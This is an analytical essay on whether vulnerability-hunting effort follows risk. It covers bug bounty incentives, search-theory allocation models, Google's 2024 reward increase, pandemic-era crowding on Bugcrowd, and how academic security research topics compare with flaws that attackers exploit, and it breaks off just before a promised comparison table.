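# Where security researchers look for vulnerabilities, and whether AI auditors change it

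## What would it mean for security audits to follow risk?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something they should not be able to do, such as read other people's messages or take over their computer. Suppose a program that opens pictures reads the size written at the top of each file and sets aside that much memory without checking that the size is correct. An attacker who writes a false size can make the program overwrite memory that it needs for something else, and with skill can make it run instructions the attacker chooses. The program opens ordinary pictures without trouble for years, so the flaw is found only if someone looks for it.

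A security audit is a deliberate search of software for vulnerabilities, and audit effort is the human time or computing that goes into it. Few people can do this well, and there is far more software than they can examine, so it matters a great deal which programs they choose. Audits would follow risk if effort went where it prevented the most harm. There is reason to doubt that it does, because the people who search have livelihoods and reputations to think about, and the software that pays best need not be the software whose failure would hurt the most people. AI systems that search code cheaply could change this by examining programs that no expert ever had time for, or they could add to the scrutiny of programs that experts already examine.

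What counts as a vulnerability depends on what a system is supposed to allow. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the term covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and conditions that permit a breach of a security policy, even an unwritten one. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) gives the example of a server that looks up internet addresses for anyone who asks, which is a vulnerability if the server should serve only one office but is the intended behaviour of a public server. The CVE Program runs the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, whose entries are called CVE records. Software companies, open-source projects, research groups and others authorised by the programme write these records, but many flaws that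 meet the definition never get one.

### Who searches, and what happens to what they find

Software companies employ their own security staff to test products before and after release, but they do not catch everything. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) starts from the premise that virtually all complex software ships with vulnerabilities. Many companies therefore run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid vulnerability reports. Google's programmes paid 632 people from 68 countries in 2023, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025). Some bounty hunters do this full time, while others have jobs elsewhere or work in universities. Smaller companies often use a platform such as HackerOne, which receives and checks reports for them.

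Academic researchers also look for flaws, usually because they can publish a paper about a new kind of attack or search method. Volunteers do some of the remaining work, especially in open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and build on. Open-source projects depend on maintainers, often unpaid, who review changes and release fixes.

Researchers also use automated searches such as fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes, which often point to a vulnerability. Google's free service OSS-Fuzz does this for more than 1,300 open-source projects, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*. Each project needs a fuzzing target, a small piece of code that feeds in the inputs. Google showed in 2023 that AI models can write these targets, according to Kilian and Ingram (2026) in *From Finding to Fixing*.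 An AI auditor, usually a language model with tools, does more of the job by searching code for vulnerabilities with little human direction. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser when told to. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, treats it as settled that finding exploitable flaws in real software no longer takes scarce expertise.

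Finding a vulnerability doesn't protect anyone by itself. CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the handling of vulnerabilities since 1988, describes the next steps in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. The finder reports the flaw to the software's maintainers, who triage the report by checking whether it is real, how serious the flaw is and whether it is already known. Developers then write and test a fix and publish it with a notice about the flaw, and everyone who runs the software has to install the update. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately and makes it public only after a fix is available or a deadline passes.

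Triage filters out many reports. At Google, most reports lead to no confirmed bug, though one report can lead to several. Some valid reports are duplicates, which describe a flaw that someone else reported earlier, and these usually earn nothing. Reviewers also rate severity, or how bad the vulnerability could be, usually on the CVSS scale from 0 to 10. For the current version of the scale, NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* lists 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or above as critical.

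Because reports and fixes drop out at every stage, where people search for flaws can differ from where they find them and where somebody fixes them. Months of searching may turn up little in a project because its code is good or because the searchers missed things. In another project, people may find dozens of flaws, of which hardly any get fixed.

### Risk, and why nobody can measure it directly

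The risk of a project is the harm to expect if its remaining flaws stay unfixed. Roughly:

risk = flaws remaining × chance that attackers use each one × harm when they do

The last term depends heavily on reach, which is how many users and how much other software depend on the project. A carelessly written game with hundreds of flaws and a few thousand players may carry less risk than a carefully written compression library with two flaws, if millions of servers load the library. A project with large reach and little maintenance or audit effort is a neglected critical project. Such projects are the natural place to check whether effort fails to follow risk.

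None of these terms can be observed directly. The number of remaining flaws is the hardest to know, and Spring argues from the theory of computation that nobody can know it in general. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property, such as being free of vulnerabilities. Spring concludes that in practice the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited. That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which still allows particular properties of a particular program to be proved. Counts of past finds are a poor substitute, because a project without a single CVE record may be sound or may never have been examined. Even heavily searched projects may have flaws left. GitHub reports that projects OSS-Fuzz has tested for years can still contain serious vulnerabilities.

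Attackers do not publish their plans, and defenders learn of an attack only when someone notices it. The chance of an attack also depends on the resources it takes. Sistany, following the computer scientist Adam Chlipala, argues that most software was safe largely because the few experts able to break it had more profitable things to do.

Any estimate of where the risk lies relies on proxies. A CVSS score rates the severity of a single flaw however many people use the program, so a critical flaw in a program with nine users is still critical. How widely software is used is easier to estimate than the other components of risk, but the estimates are incomplete because a developer can copy an open-source library into a product without telling the maintainer or anyone else.

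### Dividing a fixed amount of effort

Someone who did know the risks would still have to decide how to divide a limited amount of effort. The mathematics for this comes from the theory of search, which has military uses and which Koopman (1957) set out in three papers. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) states the basic problem as spreading a given amount of effort over a space to maximize the chance of finding a hidden object.

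For software, let *e* be the weeks of effort on a project and let λ (lambda) stand for how productive a week of searching is. If every remaining flaw has the same chance of turning up in any given week, the share of flaws found after *e* weeks is

1 − exp(−λe)

With λ = 0.02, about 2% of the flaws are found in the first week, half are found within 35 weeks, and about 14% remain unfound after 100 weeks. Engineers who study software reliability use the same curve, the Goel–Okumoto model, for faults that appear during testing. *Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction* (2024) gives a version in which the expected number of faults found by time *t* is a(1 − exp(−bt)), where *a* is the number that endless testing would reveal. The curve therefore assumes a finite stock of flaws, which Spring denies. A workable compromise is to read "all flaws" as all those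 that current methods could ever find.

If H is the harm at stake in a project, one more week of auditing after e weeks prevents about λH·exp(−λe) of harm, so each week prevents less than the one before. If the last week on one project prevents less harm than another week elsewhere would, moving that week prevents more harm overall. Audit time is therefore best divided so that the last week on each audited project prevents the same amount of harm, and a project gets no time if even its first week would prevent less than that.

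People who run fuzzers decide every day how to divide computing time among projects. *Raise or Check?* (2026) uses 968 vulnerabilities to compare five rules for deciding how many extra days of fuzzing each project should get. In nearly every project, one rule had the lowest cost per vulnerability. That is a sensible measure for a computing budget, but it gives a flaw in an obscure tool the same weight as one in a widely used library.

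Human researchers have no central planner to assign their weeks. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, write the prize for a valid report as the bounty plus a gain in reputation. A researcher collects it only by being first, and bears the cost of the search either way. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, model scientists in much the same way, weighing the prestige of a discovery against the work they would have to set aside. The money part of this is open to measurement through the supply elasticity, the percentage change in reports received divided by the percentage change in reward. An elasticity of 0.2 means that doubling the reward brings in about a fifth more reports. (Wang and colleagues count confirmed bugs, and use the average reward actually paid, not the posted maximum.)

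We can model researchers' incentives by replacing H in the formula with R, the total money and reputation a researcher could earn from a project. Researchers who spend each week on the project where it earns them the most will equalise λR·exp(−λe) across projects. This gives the best division of effort only if R is proportional to H.

Suppose there are 100 weeks of effort available for two projects, with 100 units of harm at stake in A and 50 in B. Finding every flaw in A would prevent 100 units of harm.

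| Who decides | λ | Weeks on A | Weeks on B | Harm prevented (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planner who knows the risks | 0.02 | 67 | 33 | 98 |
| A planner who splits evenly | 0.02 | 50 | 50 | 95 |
| Researchers, when B pays 2 | 0.02 | 100 | 0 | 86 |
| Researchers, when B pays 2 | 0.2 | 60 | 40 | almost 150 |
| Researchers, when B pays nothing | 0.2 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

In the best division, the last week on either project prevents about half a unit of harm. Researchers who follow the pay never get to B, because they would have to spend 196 weeks on A before B paid as well. Their last week on A prevents only about 0.27 units, while a first week on B would have prevented about 1. A planner who knows nothing about risk and splits the time evenly still comes within three units of the best result, partly because the stakes in this example differ only by a factor of two. Even so, this suggests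 that poor knowledge of risk can be less of a problem than a strong incentive to work on the wrong project.

### When searching gets cheaper

The fourth row of the table is the hopeful case for AI auditors. If every week of searching becomes ten times as productive and nothing about the pay changes, the misallocation nearly disappears. Researchers still go where the pay is, but after about 20 weeks they have taken so much out of A that only 2 units of pay remain there, the same as in untouched B. From then on they divide their time equally between the two.

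The example leaves out crowding. In it, researchers arrive one after another, and each can see what is left. If they all search at once and only the first finder collects, each can expect a share of the pot proportional to their share of the effort. With 100 weeks of search on A, the average week there earns 1, while a single week on B would earn about 0.36. So nobody moves to B, even though search is ten times as productive.

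Kleinberg and Oren (2011), in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, prove that when scientists who succeed at a project split credit in proportion to its importance, their choices of project are in general not the best ones for society. The same happens in the two-project example. When λ is 0.02, as it was originally, and B pays 50, so that pay matches harm exactly, researchers who race each other still put about 91 weeks into A instead of the optimal 67, and prevent about 92 units of harm instead of 98. Kleinberg and Oren also show that giving credit out of proportion to importance can fix this, which here would mean overpaying for B.

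The shape of the curve matters even more. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne and found that discoveries peaked within weeks of launch and then fell off roughly as 1/t^0.4, with *t* the time since launch. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) describes the same kind of slow decline, a power law, for simple fuzzing. On such a curve, discoveries become rarer but never stop. Making researchers ten times as productive then raises the next week's yield on A and B by the same factor, so they have no new reason to switch projects. If A pays 100 and B pays 2, as in the example, B would get less than one week in 100 however productive the search became.

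The HackerOne figures don't measure this cleanly. They track finds over calendar time, so they combine the effects of bugs becoming harder to find and researchers leaving. Maillart and colleagues found that researchers switch to newly launched programmes because the chance of a further find falls faster than the reward for it rises. This is evidence that depleted targets push researchers elsewhere, though these researchers moved to other programmes that also offered rewards.

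If B pays nothing, as in the last row of the table, the hopeful result fails completely: all 100 weeks go to A, where most of them find nothing, and B's 50 units of harm remain. In theory, a tiny reward would prevent this. With λ = 0.2 and researchers who can see what is left, a payoff in B of a millionth of A's would draw about 15 weeks and turn up 95% of B's flaws. But this assumes the researchers' time is free. Bounty hunters, like the scientists in Bergstrom and colleagues' model, have other work they could do, and an AI auditor uses computing that somebody has to pay for. When B pays 2, the first week on B earns 0.4, so if a week is worth more than that elsewhere, nobody looks at B.

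The other limit is that "harm prevented" in the table measures harm found. A vulnerability stops being dangerous when a maintainer fixes it and users install the fix. According to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013), the Goel–Okumoto curve assumes that developers remove every fault instantly and perfectly. In practice, many flaws stay unfixed. Sistany cites Verizon's figure that in 2025 organisations fully fixed 26% of the vulnerabilities in a catalogue of actively exploited flaws, down from 38% the year before. If B's unpaid maintainer has time to fix a tenth of what the searchers report, the 40 weeks on B prevent about 5 units of harm, not 50.

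## Do bug bounties draw researchers to the riskiest software?

Bug bounties partly draw researchers to the riskiest software. They steer researchers towards the flaws a company pays most for, which are usually the ones that would do it the most damage. When Google raised its rewards steeply in 2024, researchers found far more flaws in its most sensitive services. But most software has no bounty, so bounties can't draw researchers to it.

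### Which software carries a bounty

*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) counts about 3,300 bounty programmes worldwide on the two largest platforms, HackerOne and Bugcrowd. The United States alone has more than 10,000 software publishers and 60,000 firms that write custom software. The paper also cites a finding that 80% of the Forbes 500, a list of very large companies, had no programme for receiving vulnerability reports, paid or unpaid. Those figures are a few years old, but coverage was still thin in 2025, when HackerOne had a little over 1,950 customer programmes.

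Many programmes are also private, so only researchers the company invites can take part. On Bugcrowd, more than 90% of the programmes launched between 2017 and 2021 were private, according to Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues (2022), in *The Simple Economics of an External Shock on a Crowdsourced "Bug Bounty Platform"*. Researchers mostly test websites. In the survey behind HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), 96% said they worked on web applications and 14% on desktop software. A compression library that millions of servers load is neither a web application nor desktop software, and it often has no owner with a budget for rewards.

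The largest bug bounty programmes pay researchers millions of dollars a year. Google's vulnerability reward program (VRP) paid over $17 million in 2025, more than 40% above the year before, according to the company's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* reports that 747 people were paid, an average of about $23,000 each. About $10 million of the total was for Chrome, Google Cloud, and Android with Google's own devices. Microsoft paid over $20 million to 562 researchers in the year to June 2026, up from $17 million to 344 researchers the year before, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. By October 2025 Apple had paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since opening its programme to the public in 2020, and it was doubling its top award to $2 million. HackerOne (2026)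 counts $89.1 million in payments by its customers and 92,194 valid reports in the year to June 2026.

The latest totals include bugs that people found with the help of AI, so data from before 2025 are a better guide to how human researchers respond to money.

A small number of programmes supply most of the money. On HackerOne, the ten largest paid $21.6 million of the $81 million total in the year to June 2025, and the hundred largest paid $51.4 million, or 63%. The others averaged about $16,000 each, enough for some 15 rewards at the platform's average of $1,090. Researchers' earnings are also uneven. The best-paid researcher made $1.08 million in those twelve months, while the median researcher made $13,800. The hundred top earners made $31.8 million, which would be 39% of the year's total, but HackerOne also calls them "all-time earners", so the figure may cover more than that year.

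The share of Bugcrowd's rewards going to its hundred best-paid researchers fell from 43% in 2017 to 23% in 2020. Zrahia and colleagues take this as a sign that no group of researchers has much market power. But a hundred people still collected nearly a quarter of the money on a platform with thousands of active researchers, so their choice of what to examine matters a good deal.

### What a larger crowd finds

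Across the 35 HackerOne programmes that Maillart and colleagues studied, the number of flaws found grows as *h* to the power 1.10, where *h* is the number of researchers enrolled. Doubling the number of researchers therefore goes with about 2.14 times as many flaws. Taken literally, this means that the number of flaws found per researcher keeps rising as the crowd grows, even from ten researchers to a thousand.

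I would be wrong to take it literally, for two reasons.

Programmes that cover more software have more flaws to find and also attract more people, so the number of researchers and the number of flaws found would rise together even if researchers crowded each other badly. The data also include only rewards, so someone who searched for a month and found nothing does not appear in them. Everyone counted has therefore found at least one flaw, which by itself would push the exponent towards 1.

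The finding about individual researchers is more robust. Maillart and colleagues estimate the expected payoff by multiplying how often researchers reach a *k*-th find by the total reward they have earned by then. Within one programme, this payoff falls as *k* to the power −0.45, so it is about a third as large at ten finds as at one. Across all programmes, it rises slowly, as *k* to the power 0.19. Their explanation is that each researcher has particular skills and habits, finds the bugs those happen to uncover, and then does better by moving to another programme.

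Older programmes seem to lose reports when researchers move on to newly launched ones. Each additional launch in a month was associated with 1.2 to 2.3 fewer reports at an existing programme. Researchers don't move to a project with no programme, because it has no launch to announce and no entry in the platform's directory. Its *h* is zero, so the formula gives zero flaws found, however many the project has.

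Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, dispute that new programmes take reports from old ones. They used HackerOne's internal data from August 2014 to January 2020, including private programmes, and found no significant effect. They suggest that Maillart and colleagues may have the causation backwards, because companies could be joining when they see existing programmes doing well. But launches would then coincide with busy months, which would hide a loss of reports. They also mention a more likely reason for the difference, which is that private programmes keep a steadier group of researchers, who have less reason to leave when a new programme opens.

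Legal risk keeps some researchers away from software whose owners haven't invited them to test it. Sridhar and Ng cite a survey of 1,698 of HackerOne's top researchers, in which nearly a quarter had held back a vulnerability for fear of liability because the company had no disclosure policy. This fear is a serious obstacle to testing another company's website, but it probably explains little of the neglect of open-source code, which researchers can run on their own computers.

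### Google triples its top reward

The best evidence on the effect of rewards comes from Google. In July 2024 it raised its main programme's rewards, which had barely changed since 2013, and increased the maximum from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. Their data cover 957 bugs from 487 researchers and exclude bugs found through grants or live events.

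Google sorts its services into tiers. Tier 0 consists of domains where a flaw would have global impact, and Tier 3 includes acquired companies and other low-priority services. Both before and after July 2024, a researcher who could run their own code on Google's servers through one of the least important services earned $5,000 at most. Reviewers also mark some reports as high merit, meaning that they are exceptionally good. The results differ greatly between these groups:

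| Bugs | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in bugs | Rise in average reward | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 37% | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 55% | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 211% | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | 0.3 | 3.3 | about 900% | about 124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

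The total rose by about 13 bugs a month, but it's unclear whether the rewards caused the rise. Wang and colleagues fitted separate lines to the monthly counts before and after July 2024 and measured the jump between them. They estimated a jump of 10 bugs a month, with an interval from 8 fewer to 28 more. The rise also disappears without Google Cloud bugs, which made up roughly 40% of the reports before Google gave Cloud its own programme in October 2024. The publicity around that launch may have brought in reports, but in December Google offered a large grant to a few of its top researchers, which took their attention away from the main programme.

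The evidence is stronger for Tier 0, where there was a statistically significant jump of 2.3 bugs a month at July 2024. Google's abuse and open-source programmes, the two whose rewards stayed the same, had no significant change in any category of bug.

I think the direction of the effect is well supported, but its size, an elasticity of 7.24, is very uncertain. The published shares imply only about six Tier 0 bugs in the 18 months before the change, against 20 in the six months after. With so few bugs in the earlier period, a couple more or fewer would move the estimate a lot, which is why the interval is so wide. The old reward table also had no Tier 0 column, so some of the jump may come from a change in how reviewers labelled bugs.

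Some of the effort came from elsewhere in Google's programme. The share of bugs in Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google applications, fell by about half, and their number fell from roughly ten a month before the change to seven after. Rewards for Tier 2 had also gone up, but by less. By late 2025 researchers were finding fewer Tier 0 bugs again, perhaps because they had already found the ones within reach.

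Wang and colleagues also looked at who found the extra bugs. People who had reported to the programme before accounted for a larger share of Tier 0 and high-merit bugs than in earlier periods, so the money seems to have redirected them. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, and most newcomers never find a valid bug. But a small group of very productive people arrived after the change, none of them from Google's other programmes. Wang and colleagues think some may have come from other companies' bounties, since to their knowledge no major competing programme changed its rewards in that period, but they had no data from those programmes to check this. If they are right, part of Google's gain came at the expense of other programmes, and the number of flaws found across all software rose by less than the number found in Google's.

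Researchers rarely moved between Google's own programmes, before or after the rise. Google's staff attributed this to differences in the software each one covers. Someone who knows how to attack web services can't quickly switch to low-level code, which makes it harder for a modest reward to attract experts to an unfamiliar library, even if nobody else is looking at it.

### Why other researchers looked indifferent to pay

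Sridhar and Ng published the first academic estimate of the elasticity of valid reports with respect to bounty size, putting it between 0.1 and 0.2. They related the number of valid reports a programme receives each month to the logarithm of its average bounty and found a coefficient of about 0.8. The median programme receives four valid reports a month, so its elasticity is 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.2, and doubling its average bounty would bring about one extra report every two months. They conclude that researchers care mostly about things other than money.

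This fits the Google results better than it seems to, because Google's elasticity for all bugs together is 0.21, almost the same. The high figures appear only when the bugs are separated by type, and Sridhar and Ng had no measure of each report's severity or value. Tier 0 bugs are so rare that they barely affect the total. An extra three a month adds about 8% to the 35 bugs Google was already receiving, and because average pay rose 177%, this raises the overall elasticity by only 0.05. A study that counts every valid report equally could easily miss a tenfold increase in the most important ones.

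The two studies also describe similar people. HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng that new researchers, eager for exposure, hardly respond to the size of the bounty, while the best researchers do respond to it. Wang and colleagues distinguish professionals, who live partly on bounties and choose their targets, from incidental researchers, who report bugs they come across while using Google products. Paying incidental researchers more doesn't help them come across more bugs. They are the majority of participants, so they dominate any count of reports.

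Both of the low estimates may be too low. Severe flaws take longer to find and earn higher bounties, so a programme with a high average bounty may receive fewer reports even if higher rewards attract researchers. At Google, the average reward depends partly on what people find, and it rose by 76% even in the two programmes whose posted rewards did not change. An estimate that divides by such a rise makes researchers look less responsive to rewards than they are.

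The elasticity for high-severity bugs was only 0.24, even though Google was paying more than three times as much for them on average. Severity describes what an attack can do and the tier describes where the flaw is, so Google's money had a much clearer effect on where researchers looked than on how severe the flaws they found were. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to use rewards to send experts to neglected software, provided someone funds the rewards.

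### What happened when many more people searched

The opposite change happened during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the number of searchers jumped and the rewards did not. Many people lost their jobs or went on leave in the spring of 2020, and some of them tried bug hunting. Zrahia and colleagues compared March to May 2020 on Bugcrowd with the same months in the years around it. Active researchers rose 72% over 2019, and submissions rose 151%, from 21,157 to 53,098. Submissions from Turkey rose from 472 to 7,724.

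Most of the additional valid reports were duplicates. The number of valid reports rose from 9,525 to 25,864, but the share that earned money fell from 36% to 16%, so paid reports grew by only about a fifth. The average payment per valid report, including unpaid ones, fell to $122, from at least $341 in each of the previous three years. Most newcomers could enter only public programmes, where 7% of valid reports earned money. A year later, researchers who had joined during the pandemic were submitting 89% fewer reports.

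If 72% more researchers produce about 20% more paid finds, the exponent is roughly a third, far below the 1.10 that Maillart and colleagues measured across programmes. The newcomers were less experienced, so the comparison overstates the effect of crowding. But the estimate comes from a sudden change in the number of researchers, so it is a better guide to what happens when many people converge on a fixed set of targets. In the two-project example, most of the new effort went to project A, where it duplicated earlier finds.

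Zrahia and colleagues blame a shortage of targets. Companies launched more private programmes that spring, but the number of public ones did not grow unusually fast. They calculate that the number of paid reports would have more than doubled if programmes had multiplied as fast as researchers and the share of reports that were paid had stayed at its usual level. We can't tell from Bugcrowd's records whether any researchers grew tired of duplicates and turned to software outside the platform. The sharp fall in activity the next year suggests that many of them stopped or found other work.

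### How researchers choose a programme

Akgul and colleagues asked bug hunters directly. First, 56 of them listed whatever they consider when choosing a programme and whatever they gain from bounties. Another survey had 159 people rate the resulting factors, and the team then interviewed 24 hunters. From the ratings they calculated a worth for each factor, such that the chance of a hunter preferring factor *j* to factor *k* is

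worth of *j* ÷ (worth of *j* + worth of *k*)

Scope, meaning the systems a programme lets people test, ranked first among the reasons for choosing a programme, with a worth of 0.156. Expected reward (0.120), the table of rewards for each kind of bug (0.117) and familiarity with the technology (0.113) came next. Most interviewees liked a wide scope because it gives them more places to find bugs. Seven said that the reward table poorly predicts their earnings, which depend on how many bugs they can find. Someone who expects to find three times as many bugs in one programme would earn more there even if it paid half as much per bug.

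This helps explain how people can care about money and still respond weakly to a change in rewards. When asked about the benefits of bug hunting in general, the hunters ranked money first (0.191) and learning second (0.170). Altruism scored 0.062, so by the formula a hunter would rate money above it about three times in four. Reputation came near the bottom, which fits poorly with Sridhar and Ng's suggestion that researchers work largely for experience and standing. But people may be reluctant to admit they care about reputation, and a survey can't show whether they are.

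The 15 reasons that hunters gave for choosing a programme don't include how much harm a flaw there could do to the public. The closest are whether the company is well known or the hunter's friends use its products (0.047), and its line of business, such as healthcare (0.021). Hunters would be expected to choose scope over line of business in almost nine comparisons out of ten. Several said they cared about making companies secure, but they are choosing how to spend their spare time and have little information about public risk.

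Some researchers look for targets that pay nothing. One interviewee sought out programmes without monetary rewards because vulnerabilities are easier to find there. Bugcrowd hosts such programmes and gives points for valid reports, and these points improve a researcher's chance of being invited to a private programme that pays. So an unpaid target can attract attention if a platform lists it and gives credit for the work. An open-source project that isn't listed can offer only the maintainers' thanks and perhaps a CVE record naming the finder.

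### Whose loss sets the price

If researchers follow rewards among the programmes open to them, the way companies set those rewards affects which software gets examined. A company has reason to pay in proportion to the harm a flaw would do to the company itself, through lost customers, repair costs or embarrassment, and that may differ from the harm to the public.

The flaws in Google's own services that would hurt the company most are largely the ones that would hurt the public most, because very many people depend on the services Google classes as Tier 0. After July 2024, a researcher who could run code on Google's servers earned up to $101,010 if the flaw was in a Tier 0 service and $75,000 if it was in an ordinary one. The tiers are a reasonable measure of how many people a service reaches, and researchers responded to them.

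Apple's $2 million reward is for chains of flaws that could do what sophisticated spyware does. Such attacks usually have few victims, though the harm to each can be severe. Competition from exploit brokers, who buy flaws to resell them, may also help explain rewards this large. Wang and colleagues note that brokers tend to offer far more than bounty programmes do, for a much narrower range of flaws. A company that wants to hear about those flaws first has to consider what a broker would pay, which depends on how useful the flaw is to an attacker.

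The gap between private loss and public harm is wider for software that other organisations build on. Sridhar and Ng say that when a company sells software to other businesses, those businesses bear some of the harm from a flaw, which may make the seller less responsive. They also found that finance companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries, and retailers about 1.4 fewer, though they warn that these estimates are uncertain. One explanation is that criminals pay well for flaws in banks, so some people sell them instead of reporting them. Another is that banks have better security, so there are fewer flaws to find. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, the first of which would suggest that banks are at more risk and the second that they are at less.

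It is also unclear whether researchers favour companies with more users. Maillart and colleagues found that organisations with more web traffic received more reports. Sridhar and Ng studied more programmes, used Twitter followers as their measure, and found almost no effect. A company at the 75th percentile for followers received only 0.09 more valid reports a month than one at the 25th. Their model included pay, revenue, industry, age and followers, but explained less than 4% of the variation in monthly reports. Much of the rest came from lasting differences between programmes that they couldn't identify. One obvious candidate is scope, which the hunters in Akgul and colleagues' study put first but Sridhar and Ng didn't measure.

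Since December 2025, Microsoft has offered bounties for critical flaws in third-party or open-source code if they have a "direct and demonstrable impact" on its online services (Microsoft, 2025). Computer Weekly's *Microsoft expands bug bounty scheme to include third-party software* adds that this applies where the code has no bounty programme of its own, and that Microsoft may write the fix or help the code's owner to do so. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft paid a little over $800,000 for flaws that would not have qualified before, about 4% of its total bounty payments, and that sum also covers flaws in some of its own cloud services. The programme pays nothing for a flaw in a library that Microsoft doesn't use, even if a thousand hospitals run it.

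## Does published security research study what gets attacked?

Researchers can earn recognition without a company funding a bounty, so they could study software that no bounty covers, but they do so only in part. Academics have studied memory errors and phones at length, both of which attackers exploit, but have paid much less attention to the servers, firewalls and management tools that organisations run. Attackers now find nearly half of the new flaws they use in those products.

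### How recognition pays

Bounty hunters rate reputation low among their motives, but academic careers depend on it. Academics in computer security need papers at a few leading conferences, above all IEEE Security and Privacy, USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS. These four accept between 5% and 20% of submissions, according to *Who Shares What?* (Walter, Sauerwein and Woods, 2024). Reviewers want new ideas, so a paper that used a familiar method to find ten more flaws of a familiar kind in an obscure library would struggle to get in, however many people rely on the library.

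Hacker conferences such as DEF CON and Black Hat choose talks by practitioners, and a striking attack on a product the audience knows makes a good talk. The organisers of the Pwn2Own contest publish a list of eligible products in advance and pay whoever breaks into one first. The list began with browsers and laptops and now includes business servers, cars and home routers.

People who discover a flaw sometimes give it a name and a logo, as with Heartbleed in 2014 and the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown in 2018. The press covers a named flaw only if it affects many readers, so this kind of fame is a fairly good sign that a flaw is widespread, but few flaws get it.

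CVE records can credit the person who found the flaw, and anyone can count these credits. A flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts traffic for much of the internet, adds one credit, the same as a flaw in a hobby project. Counting credits therefore rewards people for finding many flaws, which is easiest in unmaintained code.

### What the conferences cover

The largest study of conference topics is *Four decades of security and privacy research*, by Demir, Böttger and colleagues (2026). They used software to sort 13,134 papers, published at 11 leading conferences between 1980 and 2023, into 100 topics based on their wording. When they checked a sample by hand, the assigned topic fitted about 85% of the time. They left out journals and conferences devoted to cryptography.

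The biggest topic is processor side channels, with 469 papers. These attacks work out secrets from side effects of a processor's work, such as how long a calculation takes. Android apps come next with 448 papers, then the analysis of cryptographic protocols with 423 and blockchains with 414. Detecting flaws in web applications has 134, and patching and vulnerability management has fewer than 95. Machine learning security has grown fastest in recent years, from 68 papers in 2020 to 173 in 2023.

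Fashion explains some of this. Demir and colleagues estimate that if the average paper has 100 citations, a paper on the fastest-growing topic gets about 17 more than one on the fastest-shrinking topic. Publishing at a top-ranked conference is associated with 65 more. Some of that difference is because better papers get into better conferences, but getting in clearly matters more for citations than having a fashionable topic.

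They use blockchain as their example of research misled by fashion. In their view, it never mattered much outside cryptocurrencies, and researchers took it up because they were competing for grants and prestige. That seems too harsh, since thieves steal large sums from cryptocurrency projects and research on these thefts is clearly useful. Still, blockchain may not have deserved three times as many papers as flaws in web applications.

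Hacker conferences focus more on attack than academic conferences do. Walter and colleagues collected 9,728 abstracts from four academic and six industry conferences between 2014 and 2022, and had a language model label each one as offensive, defensive or neutral. At DEF CON, 64% of talks were offensive, while all four academic conferences accepted more defensive work than offensive. The model agreed with human readers on 92% of a sample, so these figures are fairly reliable. The results on which stage of an attack each talk covered are much less reliable, because two methods of sorting the abstracts agreed only 67% of the time. Only about 5% of academic authors also spoke at industry or insurance conferences, so the two groups mostly get recognition from different people.

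### What attackers use

The *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It had 1,401 entries in August 2025. Uzbekistan's computer emergency team, UZCERT, counts 350 Microsoft flaws in it, nearly 24% of the total, followed by Apple with 86, Cisco with 82 and Adobe with 76. Heise's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025* shows a similar order for that year's additions, with 39 for Microsoft, 9 for Apple, 8 each for Cisco and Fortinet, and 7 each for Chromium, Ivanti and the Linux kernel. Fortinet and Ivanti sell equipment and software that connect company networks to the outside world. Microsoft runs one of the largest bounty programmes, but the heavy scrutiny has not stopped attackers from using its flaws.

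Google's threat researchers track zero-days, flaws that attackers use before a fix exists. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 in 2025. Of these, 43 (48%) were in technology for organisations, the highest share they had recorded. Operating systems for phones and computers accounted for 44% and browsers for less than 10%, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

Different kinds of attackers target different products. ITPro's *Organizations hit by 90 zero-day vulnerabilities last year* reports that just over half of the zero-days Google's researchers could attribute to state espionage groups were in security appliances and edge devices, the equipment at the border of a network. Companies that sell surveillance tools preferred phones and browsers.

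### A rough comparison

No published study seems to have compared conference topics with the flaws that attackers use. The table below makes a rough comparison using Google's zero-day shares, the closest topics from Demir and colleagues, and the 20 newest entries in CISA's catalogue as of late August 2025, which were sorted by hand for this comparison.

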